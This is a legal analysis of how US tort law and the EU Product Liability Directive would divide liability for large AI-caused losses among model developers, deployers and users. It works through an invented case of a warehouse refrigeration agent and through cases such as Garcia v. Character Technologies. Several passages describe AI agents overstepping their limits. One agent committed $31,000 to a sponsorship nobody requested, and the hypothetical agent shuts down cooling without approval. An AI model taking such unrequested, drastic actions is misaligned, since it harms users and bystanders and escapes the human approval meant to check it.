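# Apportioning responsibility for large damages among AI developers, deployers and users

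## The AI supply chain and the steps of a damages claim

Tort law lets someone harmed by another's wrongful or injurious conduct sue for money. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, though legislatures now add statutes. The textbook case has one wrongdoer and one victim, but harm from an artificial intelligence system tends to involve more people. One company trains the underlying model, a second builds it into a product, a third uses the product, and the injured person may never have dealt with any of them. When the damage runs to hundreds of millions of dollars, a court has to decide which companies are liable, which of them the victims can pursue for the whole amount, and how the companies then divide the damages, a process lawyers call apportionment.

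Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that tort law has long had ways to spread liability over several parties, but that debate about AI has mostly overlooked them and focused on whether to blame the human who gave the instruction or the company that built the system. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and professors, usually "restates" rules that courts have already made. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the Institute's AI project, says in the ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that there is too little case law on AI to restate. He lists the allocation of responsibility along a "multi-layered supply chain" among the hard questions. The Institute is therefore writing principles instead, and only for bodily injury and property damage. Its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* was still in draft when the project's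 advisers met in June 2026, while legislators argued over their own liability bills.

### The parties in the chain

The AI supply chain runs from the training of a model to its use, but it is less orderly than the word "chain" suggests. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps a network of about 9,700 organisations, starting from 36 model providers and drawing on more than 13,000 public documents. Many of these organisations hold several positions at once. OpenAI, for instance, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. The names below therefore describe roles, and the same company may appear in court in two of them.

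The **developer** trains the underlying model and releases it. A modern model consists of a vast array of numbers, called weights, which a learning algorithm adjusts repeatedly until the outputs are right. Programmers do not write the model's behaviour directly, and the developer cannot simply read it off the weights. The developer does choose the training data, the later training that shapes the model's conduct, the safety tests and the form of release. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that the form of release determines how much control the developer keeps. Under closed release, outsiders can use the model only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The developer can watch for suspicious use, correct flaws and cut customers off. Under open release, the developer posts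 the weights for anyone to download and can then no longer monitor or repair the copies. Some developers choose a middle course and give trusted parties fuller access than the public gets.

A **fine-tuner** trains an existing model further, usually on specialised data, to give it a new skill or manner. This can also remove safeguards. The developer can notice the problem and suspend access if the fine-tuner works through its API, provided it has the staff and systems to check. It has no such control over a fine-tuner who works on downloaded weights.

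The **host** supplies the computers the model runs on. It can switch the model off, but a cloud company that only rents out machines has little opportunity to know what the model is doing on them. A host that also sells access to the model through its own API is in a position much closer to the developer's and could monitor requests too.

The **deployer** builds the model into a product or service and offers it to others. A single supply chain may contain several deployers. The deployer writes the standing instructions, connects the model to outside tools and limits what the product may do without asking for permission. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that many deployers have fewer resources and less technical skill than the developer, although they are the ones who adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs.

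The **user** operates the finished system. Users know best what they are using it for, and so what would go wrong if it failed, but they may know nothing of weaknesses that the developer has already found. They also have less control when the system is an AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. Yao contrasts asking a model to draft an email, which the user then reads and sends or discards, with telling an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the purchase with no further human input. The user chose only the goal, and neither the user nor the developer may be able to reconstruct with confidence the steps the agent took. Agents do take steps that nobody asked for. One agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship when its user had wanted a speaking slot at Davos.

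The **injured third party**, whom Reed and colleagues call the recipient, is at the end of the chain. This person is affected by the system's action but had no part in producing it, and may be the user's customer or a stranger.

None of these parties sees the whole system. Reed and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial secrecy, which stops suppliers from passing their knowledge of risks down the chain, and partly to suppliers not realising that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when one company's component is combined with another's, so no single party created them. Reed and colleagues are writing about regulation, and they conclude that placing every duty on one party would make it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. Tort law can answer part of that objection, since a court can hold several parties liable at once and give each a different share.

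The EU's AI Act uses the term "deployer" differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes three roles under the Act: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer. The Act's system provider is roughly the deployer described above, and its deployer is the user. The same dependence exists under the Act, because a company that builds a system on someone else's model relies on that supplier for assurances about how the model behaves.

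### An invented example

The following case is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. A developer releases a general-purpose model. A deployer builds it into an agent that controls warehouse refrigeration. The user, a warehouse company, puts the agent in charge of its cooling. The agent shuts the cooling down at hundreds of sites. Food and medicines spoil, equipment is ruined, and some of the spoiled medicines injure patients. Shops and clinics that were waiting for deliveries lose sales, though they owned none of the stock.

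| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spoiled stock and equipment | $600 million |
| Injuries from spoiled medicines | $200 million |
| Revenue lost by shops and clinics that owned none of the stock | $450 million |
| Total | $1.25 billion |

The total is deliberately above $1 billion, a figure at which frontier-AI laws and bills often place a legal threshold.

In most of the United States, a court can assign a percentage of responsibility to each party, including the claimants. In this example, the claimants carry 20% because some of them ignored temperature alarms. Applying the same percentage to every claimant keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is unfair to the patients, who had no alarms to ignore.

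| Party | Share of responsibility | Able to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | Any sum |
| Deployer | 40% | $100 million |
| User | 20% | $60 million |
| Claimants | 20% | Not applicable |

### What a claimant has to prove

The ordinary tort claim is negligence, or carelessness that causes harm. The US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists its elements as duty, breach, injury and causation. The claimant has to show that each element is more than 50% likely to be true (Choi, 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*).

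Claimants can usually establish a duty of care when people or property suffer physical harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) stresses that everyone owes reasonable care to those whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. A contract can sometimes limit that duty, but the duty does not come from a contract. A patient who takes a spoiled medicine can therefore sue the developer of the refrigeration model without having been its customer. Many courts, however, dismiss claims for pure economic loss, which is income lost without any injury to the claimant's own person or property. Choi gives the usual reasons: the losses are hard to measure, they could spread without limit, and the parties could have dealt with the risk by contract. The $450 million that the shops and clinics lost falls into this category.

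Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Courts judge this by what a reasonably prudent person in that line of work would have done, so an AI hobbyist cannot plead ignorance of a technique that competent modellers commonly use. The standard does not require anyone to adopt cutting-edge research. Following industry practice helps a defendant but does not prove reasonable care, since the whole industry may be careless. Choi suggests that because AI methods are still changing quickly, AI may suit the looser test that courts apply to doctors and lawyers, under which a practitioner who follows one established school of practice is not in breach even if others disagree with it.

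Causation has two parts. The first is but-for causation. A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, and one harm can have many. Suppose the warehouses would have stayed cold if the developer had tested its model properly, and would also have stayed cold if the deployer had required a human to approve any shutdown. Each company's failure is then a but-for cause of the entire loss, and neither can deny causation by blaming the other. The claimant has a harder time when a developer argues that better precautions would have made no difference.

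Proximate cause, which newer texts call the "scope of liability", is the legal limit on how far responsibility extends. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a judgement of public policy about whether the connection between breach and injury is direct enough, and courts usually ask what the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. AI makes this test harder to apply. Yao doubts that it is much use if the developer cannot predict a particular error and the user cannot predict the steps the agent will take. Choi thinks the difficulty is smaller, because the defendant need only have foreseen the general kind of injury, not the precise way it happened. A refrigeration agent's failure to refrigerate is surely foreseeable in that sense. Yao accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but replies that courts cannot use it to divide fault among several parties.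 That seems right, and it is why the division needs its own rules. A California statute, AB 316, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from offering the system's autonomy as a standalone defence, but it does not settle how they share the loss.

There must also be an actual injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue the driver for negligence. The usual remedy for an injury is **compensatory damages**, which aim to put the claimant back where they were before it, so a claimant with $3,000 of property damage would receive $3,000. Compensatory damages can also cover pain and suffering, which is harder to value. In exceptional cases, courts may add **punitive damages** to punish especially bad conduct, though constitutional and statutory limits may restrict them. The refrigeration example involves only compensatory damages.

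Under **strict liability**, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply the rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and, in a weaker form, to sellers of defective products. A claimant in a product case has to prove that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, though Choi notes that courts now decide much of product law by reasonableness standards that resemble negligence. It is still unsettled whether an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and concludes that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Many other scholars would prefer a stricter rule. For now, a claimant against the three companies in the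 refrigeration case would be wise to prepare to prove that each was at fault.

### Four questions in a claim against several defendants

With more than one possible payer, proving those elements is only the start. The claim passes through four questions, usually in this order:

1. Who is liable at all?
2. Can the court divide the harm into parts with different causes?
3. Whom can the victim make pay the whole?
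4. How do those who paid settle up among themselves?

To hold several defendants liable, the claimant has to establish the elements above separately against each one. The claim against the developer might fail for lack of a breach while the claim against the deployer continues.

Whether the harm can be divided depends on its causes. If the agent had ruined one warehouse and an unrelated flood another, nobody would hold the deployer liable for the flood damage. Under an older Institute text, quoted on the lawyer's website Schachtman Law, courts should apportion damages when there are distinct harms or a reasonable basis for determining how much each cause contributed to a single harm. Otherwise, the injury is indivisible. Assigning percentages of responsibility does not make it divisible, because the percentages measure how much each party is to blame. A ruined pallet of insulin is still a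 single loss even if several parties share the blame.

The choice of who pays becomes serious only when the injury is indivisible. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything recoverable from any one liable defendant, even one with a small share of the blame. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage. US states differ on which rule to apply, and the contents list of the American Law Institute's *Torts* volume on apportionment sets out five "tracks" instead of a single rule. The rule determines who bears the loss when a defendant runs out of money, which is a real risk after a very large accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a court cannot collect more from a company than the company has.

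These three questions determine what the victim can collect and from whom. The fourth concerns only the defendants. A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim contribution from the others, or indemnity from a party that had promised, usually by contract, to cover its whole liability. Under Ontario's Negligence Act, which the Law Commission of Ontario quotes in its study of joint and several liability, wrongdoers are jointly and severally liable to the person who suffered the loss, but "as between themselves" each contributes according to its degree of fault, unless a contract provides otherwise. This division doesn't affect a victim who has collected in full, but it matters a great deal to a defendant that has paid in full, which can recover only as much as the other defendants are able to pay.

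## Which companies in the chain can be sued, and for what losses

Claimants in the current AI cases often plead both negligence and product liability, but not every company can be sued on both grounds. In the refrigeration example, the warehouse company did not sell an AI system, so a claimant can sue it only for negligence. The deployer sold the finished agent and can be sued on both grounds. It is less clear which claims apply to the developer, because it supplied one component of another company's product.

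### Is a model a product?

Product liability developed around physical goods. The American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, and includes other things, such as electricity, when people buy and use them in much the same way. The definition excludes services, and courts have generally excluded ideas and words too.

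The first major ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated the app as a product for her claims about its design, such as the missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for her claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Under that test, the refrigeration agent is easier to classify as a product than a chatbot, because the food spoiled as a result of what the agent did to the cooling and the complaint isn't about anything it expressed.

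Other courts disagree on whether apps and online platforms are products. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a California trial court that refused in 2023 to treat social media platforms as products but let the negligence claims continue. A defendant that wins on this point may still be found negligent. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, although the court had not accepted the product theory, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, partly on the ground that ChatGPT cannot be a product, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Another ruling may come from the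 San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which combines twelve suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should not ask whether AI is tangible when deciding whether it is a product. She thinks they should let a claim proceed when it concerns something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm, and that the scale of damage AI can do is enough to make it a product. An agent that fails at hundreds of sites at once would easily qualify. But scale is a reason for wanting liability, and it does not separate products from services very well, since a careless accounting firm can also do widespread harm.

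### What counts as a defect

Even if the agent is a product, the claimant has to show one of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, as in Sharkey's example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. Liability for this kind of defect really is strict. A design defect means the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous. Most courts decide this by weighing the design's risks against its benefits, and the 1998 Restatement requires the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative design. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that is not obvious.

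Manufacturing defects will be rare in AI, because every customer gets the same software. In a paper that The ALI Adviser summarises, Geistfeld, who leads the Institute's AI project, objects that the 1998 Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from the intended design. He argues that this makes an older test redundant. Under that test, a product was defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The refrigeration agent could fail the older test while matching its design exactly.

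The obvious claim against the deployer is for defective design, since requiring human approval before any shutdown would have kept most of the agent's usefulness at little cost. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, the claimant has to show only that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A failure-to-warn claim would fit better against the developer, if its own tests had shown the model taking drastic steps and it had not told its customers.

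### When the supplier of a component is liable

The developer did not sell the agent, so the claimant needs section 5 of the Restatement, which covers suppliers of components. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm. A supplier of a sound component is also liable if it substantially took part in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A supplier that meets neither condition is not liable just because its component ended up in a dangerous product. If it were, a company that makes switches would have to inspect all its customers' designs.

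If the deployer uses a general-purpose model through the developer's API, whether the model itself was defective depends on what caused the shutdown. If the model tends to take drastic steps that nobody requested, whatever product it runs in, the defect is in the component. If the deployer gave a sound model an ambiguous instruction and the power to switch off hundreds of sites, the defect is in the deployer's design. The developer will point to all the other products in which the same model does no harm. Publishing documentation and selling access to anyone who signs up should not count as taking a substantial part in integration, but sending engineers to help write the agent's instructions and test it on the cooling system probably should.

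Who can be sued depends partly on who fine-tuned the model. A developer that trains the model on the deployer's refrigeration data would struggle to deny that it took part in the integration. If the deployer does the training through the API, the bad behaviour may have appeared only afterwards, and the deployer looks like the maker of the altered model. Sharkey would still allow claims against the developer. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that a company selling bare-metal turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She infers that a developer who learns that customers are fine-tuning its model for harmful ends may have to warn people or build safeguards. The precedent is weaker than she suggests, because *DeVries* was a maritime case. The Court also confined the duty to products that require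 the dangerous part, and a model can be used without fine-tuning.

With an open-weight model, the claimant must first show that the developer distributed it commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks a release with a business purpose, such as making the company's other services more valuable, may qualify, and that a release without one almost certainly does not. Even a commercial developer has no part in integrating a copy it does not know about, so the claimant would need a defect that was already present when the developer posted the weights. The claimant may also be unable to prove which model was running, because there are no API logs. Ramakrishnan points out that these obstacles reward developers for choosing the riskier form of release.

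These distinctions leave a court plenty of discretion. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the same doctrine and proposes factors to guide courts: the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the setting in which the system operates, whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use, and how much each party contributed to the harm. Most of these factors would count against a developer that knew its model was running cooling plants, and in favour of one that did not.

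### Google's position in Garcia

Garcia sued both Character Technologies, which made the app, and Google. According to her complaint, two Google engineers founded Character Technologies after Google refused to release LaMDA, a chatbot model they had developed at Google. Google later supplied the start-up with cloud computing. In August 2024 the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders. In response to the suit, Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app.

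The judge rejected part of Garcia's argument, reasoning that Google would not have supplied a component if the start-up had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app ran on Google's architecture. She further alleged that the app would not have existed without Google's chips, and the judge accepted that this considerable involvement could amount to taking a substantial part in integration.

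The least convincing step in the order is its reasoning that Google could be a component supplier. Every large model needs chips and somewhere to run, so the same reasoning could cover most hosting companies. The judge contrasted Google with a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but was held not to have taken a substantial part in integrating them. That seat maker seems closer to the design of a car than a cloud company is to the design of a chatbot. The judge had stronger grounds for allowing a separate claim that Google had aided and abetted the start-up. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it, and Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its models and on the tailoring of its services to the start-up's needs.

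The order is a trial judge's view of untested allegations, and other courts are free to disagree with it. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and in July 2025 refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. Google continued to deny that it had created any component of the app, as reported in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that the agreement "in principle" extended to several similar suits.

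### Negligence as the main route

Ramakrishnan would put less weight on these distinctions. He accepts that courts may reasonably classify models as products, but thinks product liability can only supplement negligence. One reason is that product liability applies only to things a company sells or distributes. It would not apply if a thief stole a poorly guarded model and killed people with it, or if the developer used a model only inside its own business or lent it to an outside tester. The general duty of reasonable care in negligence law covers all three cases.

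He also thinks product law draws a jury's attention to the wrong things. Nobody designs a model's weights directly, so a jury asked about "an alternative design" may be puzzled when the complaint is that the developer tested too little or that its staff failed to monitor misuse. Product law's focus on consumers can also hurt victims who aren't consumers. After a bomber turned fertiliser into a weapon, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the manufacturer partly because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. The patients in the refrigeration example are also bystanders, since none of them bought the agent.

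Sharkey would answer that product liability lets victims focus on the product itself, so they don't have to reconstruct the practices of a secretive company. It also generally reaches every commercial seller in the chain of distribution, so the deployer could be liable for a defect in the model that no reasonable check would have revealed, even though it might not be liable in a negligence claim.

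Ramakrishnan addresses the problem of proof by proposing a malfunction doctrine within negligence law. A claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury, which could find carelessness without expert testimony or any other evidence of it. The idea extends *res ipsa loquitur*, the rule that some accidents are themselves evidence of negligence. He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

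A refrigeration agent that turns off the refrigeration surely malfunctions in the second sense, but it is less clear whose negligence this would be evidence of. The shutdown may have come from the model, the deployer's instructions or the way the warehouse company set the agent up. Ramakrishnan's main examples, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, point more directly to one company. A claimant who sued all three companies would still have to learn a good deal about how the system worked.

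The claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the harm. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that this will defeat many negligence claims, because nobody can trace a model's internal workings to show that more testing would have prevented the accident. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. This helps claimants suing a developer that skipped tests for drastic actions, but it helps much less when the evidence of carelessness is weak.

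Companies that product liability law tends to miss can also be held liable for negligence, including a testing firm that did its job badly or a supplier of poor training data. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts might hold many of these lesser participants liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, and perhaps exempt non-profit safety testers altogether.

His views carry some institutional weight because he and Geistfeld are the two reporters (lead drafters) of the AI principles that the American Law Institute is preparing. Geistfeld's work on reviving strict product liability suggests that the two may begin with different views. The Institute's council approved the project in October 2024, and drafts are available only to members and participants. The advisers include Sharkey and Choi, judges, claimants' lawyers, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Any principles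 they agree on will guide courts but not bind them.

### The European rules

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still deciding. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

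The maker of the finished product is liable for its defects regardless of fault, and so is the maker of a component that made the product defective. Components include intangible items, so a model inside an agent counts as one. The component maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. This resembles section 5, except that the supplier must prove that someone else's design was to blame. If the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, courts must also presume a defect unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. That is close to Ramakrishnan's proposal, and it does not require the claimant to identify a careless company.

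A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, is itself treated as a manufacturer. Where safety legislation sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Retraining downloaded weights to run cooling plants might qualify, though it is hard to say what lies outside the purpose of a model that its developer offers for almost any purpose. If the company instead retrains the model through an API, the developer would probably remain liable, because modifications that the manufacturer authorises count as within its control. The company that made the change can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part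 the change did not affect.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole of it from any of them. A careless act by a third party does not reduce that amount, although the victim's own fault can. National law governs how the companies recover from one another, except that a product manufacturer cannot recover from a very small software supplier if the manufacturer gave up that right by contract. This exception would not protect a large model developer.

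The directive covers a wide range of defendants but a much narrower range of losses. Only natural persons can claim, and they can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. They cannot recover for damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability, but in the warehouse example the type of loss matters more than any cap. Businesses have to rely on contracts or on national fault-based law, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove.

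### Losses that nobody has to pay for

American tort law compensates businesses for damaged property, but generally not for pure economic loss. The classic case is *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the people who had chartered the ship lost the use of it during the repairs. The US Supreme Court denied them compensation because the shipowner owned the damaged property and their only interest in it came from a contract. *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), which Ramakrishnan also discusses, applied similar reasoning to careless statements. Accountants had carelessly audited a company, and a lender who relied on the audit could not recover from them in negligence.

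The closest parallel to the refrigeration example is the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A months-long leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses sued for the income they lost when their customers left. The California Supreme Court held that the gas company had no duty to protect them from purely economic losses. The losses were foreseeable, but the court saw no workable way to limit who could recover, since shops just outside the affected area, and their suppliers, also lose business.

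The shops and clinics in the example are in the same position, so they would generally recover none of their $450 million. A patient could recover lost wages, because they follow from an injury, and a food company could recover the profits it loses when its own goods spoil. The warehouse company could also recover for damage to its refrigeration equipment if it bought the equipment and the agent separately, because contract law usually governs damage that a defective product does only to itself.

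| Loss | Amount | Recoverable in US tort law | Covered by the EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled stock and equipment | $600 million | $600 million | Nothing |
| Injuries from spoiled medicines | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Revenue lost by shops and clinics | $450 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | $1.25 billion | $800 million | $200 million |

American courts make exceptions to the rule where the parties had a special relationship. New Jersey's highest court went further in 1985 and let an airline sue for business it lost when a chemical leak forced it to evacuate its terminal. Ramakrishnan wants a new exception for AI agents whose behaviour would amount to fraud or another intentional wrong if a human did it, because present law may leave the victims with no remedy against a careless developer. That would not obviously help the shops and clinics, whose deliveries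 failed because of a mistake. They may have contract claims against whoever promised the deliveries, but in most states they cannot recover their losses from the three companies in tort. The claim against those companies is therefore for $800 million, before any deduction for the claimants' own share of the blame.

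## Proximate cause when a person or an AI agent acts in between

The claimants can recover the $800 million only from companies whose carelessness caused the loss, and each company can blame a later actor. The developer can blame the deployer, the deployer can blame the warehouse company, and all of them can blame the agent, which took the last step without asking anyone. Whether these arguments succeed depends on both parts of causation, the but-for test and proximate cause.

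### Whether the carelessness made a difference

The American Law Institute's main text on accidents, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010), makes the but-for test its general rule. A court asks whether the harm would still have happened without the careless part of the conduct and with everything else unchanged. For the developer, the court imagines the same model in the same warehouse, but after the tests that a careful developer would have run. If those tests would have led only to a warning that the deployer would have ignored, they would not have prevented the harm, and the developer is not liable for skipping them.

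Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and some scholars conclude that causation cannot be proved when an AI system is unpredictable. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disagrees, comparing the problem with medical malpractice, where a patient might have died even with the right treatment and courts have long had to decide cases on evidence about the odds.

AI cases may even be easier, because a company that kept its logs can rerun the same situation. Suppose the original agent shuts down the cooling in 40 of 100 reruns, and a properly tested version does so in 10. If the tested version never causes a shutdown that the original would have avoided, it prevents 30 of the original's 40 shutdowns. There is then a 75% chance that proper testing would have prevented the real shutdown, and the claimant needs more than 50%. If the tested version shut down the cooling in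 25 reruns instead, the chance would be 37.5%, and on that evidence the claim would fail.

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two causes are each enough alone. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by the railway merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. If either fire alone would have done the damage, neither was a cause under the but-for test. The Minnesota Supreme Court instead held the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, and other courts developed this into the "substantial factor" test. The 2010 Restatement drops that phrase and counts each sufficient cause as a cause. If agents from two suppliers sent a shutdown order to the same warehouse at the same moment, both would have caused the loss.

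Many courts still use the "substantial factor" test broadly. California's standard instruction tells juries to look for a factor that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. In ordinary cases, conduct doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. Massachusetts's highest court gave up the phrase for most negligence cases in *Doull v. Foster* (2021) because it thought jurors found it confusing. Where several parties' carelessness passes the test, the jury then assigns each a percentage of responsibility.

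### Whether the harm came from the risk

Every accident has countless but-for causes, so the law needs a second limit on liability. Under section 29 of the Restatement, careless parties are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. In the Restatement's illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing over the gun was careless because she might have shot somebody. The hunter isn't liable for the broken toe because it didn't result from that risk.

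Letting an agent turn off the cooling without approval is careless because goods may spoil and spoiled medicines may hurt people. The $800 million consists of those harms and the damage to the equipment. If an engineer had crashed his car on the way to restart the cooling, his injuries would probably fall outside the risks that made this careless, even though he would have stayed at home if the cooling had not been shut down.

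Section 34 applies the same limit when a force of nature or another person's independent act also contributes to the harm. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it gives someone else an opening to behave badly, which helps explain why the other person's act is often no excuse. A landlord who leaves the street door of a block of flats unlocked is careless because burglars might come in. If one does, the landlord can't call the burglary a superseding cause, since the lock was there to prevent it. A later act supersedes only when the harm falls outside the risks that the earlier party should have guarded against. Many judges still follow older tests and weigh how extraordinary the later act was and whether it was a crime.

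### A user's careless instruction

Suppose the warehouse manager tells the agent on a Friday to cut the weekend's electricity bill as far as possible, and the agent turns off the cooling. The deployer will blame the manager. Under section 34 that argument should fail, because people give vague instructions all the time and an approval step exists partly to catch them. Lawyers at the US firm Davis Wright Tremaine give the example of a person who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. They note that the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 to give consumers' agents access to online platforms, does not address who bears such a loss; for now, the general law applies.

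Superseding cause mattered more when a court had to put the whole loss on one side. Connecticut's highest court abandoned the doctrine for later negligence in *Barry v. Quality Steel Products* (2003), in which a maker of roofing brackets had blamed the employer of the workers who fell. The court reasoned that a jury could now give the maker and the employer each a share of the responsibility. It kept the doctrine for crimes, intentional wrongs and forces of nature. The claimants in the refrigeration case ignored temperature alarms after the shutdown, and their carelessness reduces the damages by 20% without ending the claim.

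A later mistake can still end liability if it is separate enough. In *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996), a tanker broke away from its mooring off Hawaii. The captain brought it to safety, then failed to plot its position and ran it aground. The US Supreme Court let stand a finding that his extraordinary carelessness was the sole proximate cause of the grounding, so Exxon could not recover the loss of the ship from the companies it blamed for the mooring. In the warehouse example, the equivalent would be a company that rescued its stock, moved it to a rented store and carelessly let it spoil there a week later. Without the shutdown the stock would not have been in that store, but the danger from the shutdown had passed.

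### A criminal's deliberate misuse

Now suppose an extortionist turns off the cooling and demands a ransom. The developer's lawyers would begin with two cases about fertiliser bombs.

*Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) arose from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The owner sued companies that had made the bomb's ingredients, arguing that they could have added something to stop the fertiliser exploding. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. It held that the manufacturers could not reasonably have foreseen what the bombers would do to their products, and that the bombers' acts superseded any carelessness. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), another federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. It stressed how hard it was to find the right ingredients, mix them properly and set off the bomb. Very few people could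 do it, so the seller had not created a temptation to which a recognisable percentage of the public would yield.

*In re September 11 Litigation* (2003) reached the opposite result. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against the airlines, the airport security companies and Boeing, which had made the planes. The defendants argued that nobody had deliberately flown an airliner into a building before, but the judge reasoned that a crash is a foreseeable result of a hijacking, whatever the hijackers intend. The claimants said that Boeing's cockpit doors were too easy to force, and the judge considered a cockpit takeover the very risk Boeing should have foreseen. The judge was ruling on the claimants' allegations, before any trial.

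The airlines and Boeing had to answer the claims against them, while the fertiliser makers did not. The purpose of the precaution explains this difference better than control on the day does, because Boeing, like the fertiliser makers, had sold its products long before the attacks. A cockpit door is there to keep intruders out, so its maker can't treat an intruder as an unforeseeable interruption. Fertiliser is meant to feed crops, and the bombers had to turn it into a bomb before it could kill anyone.

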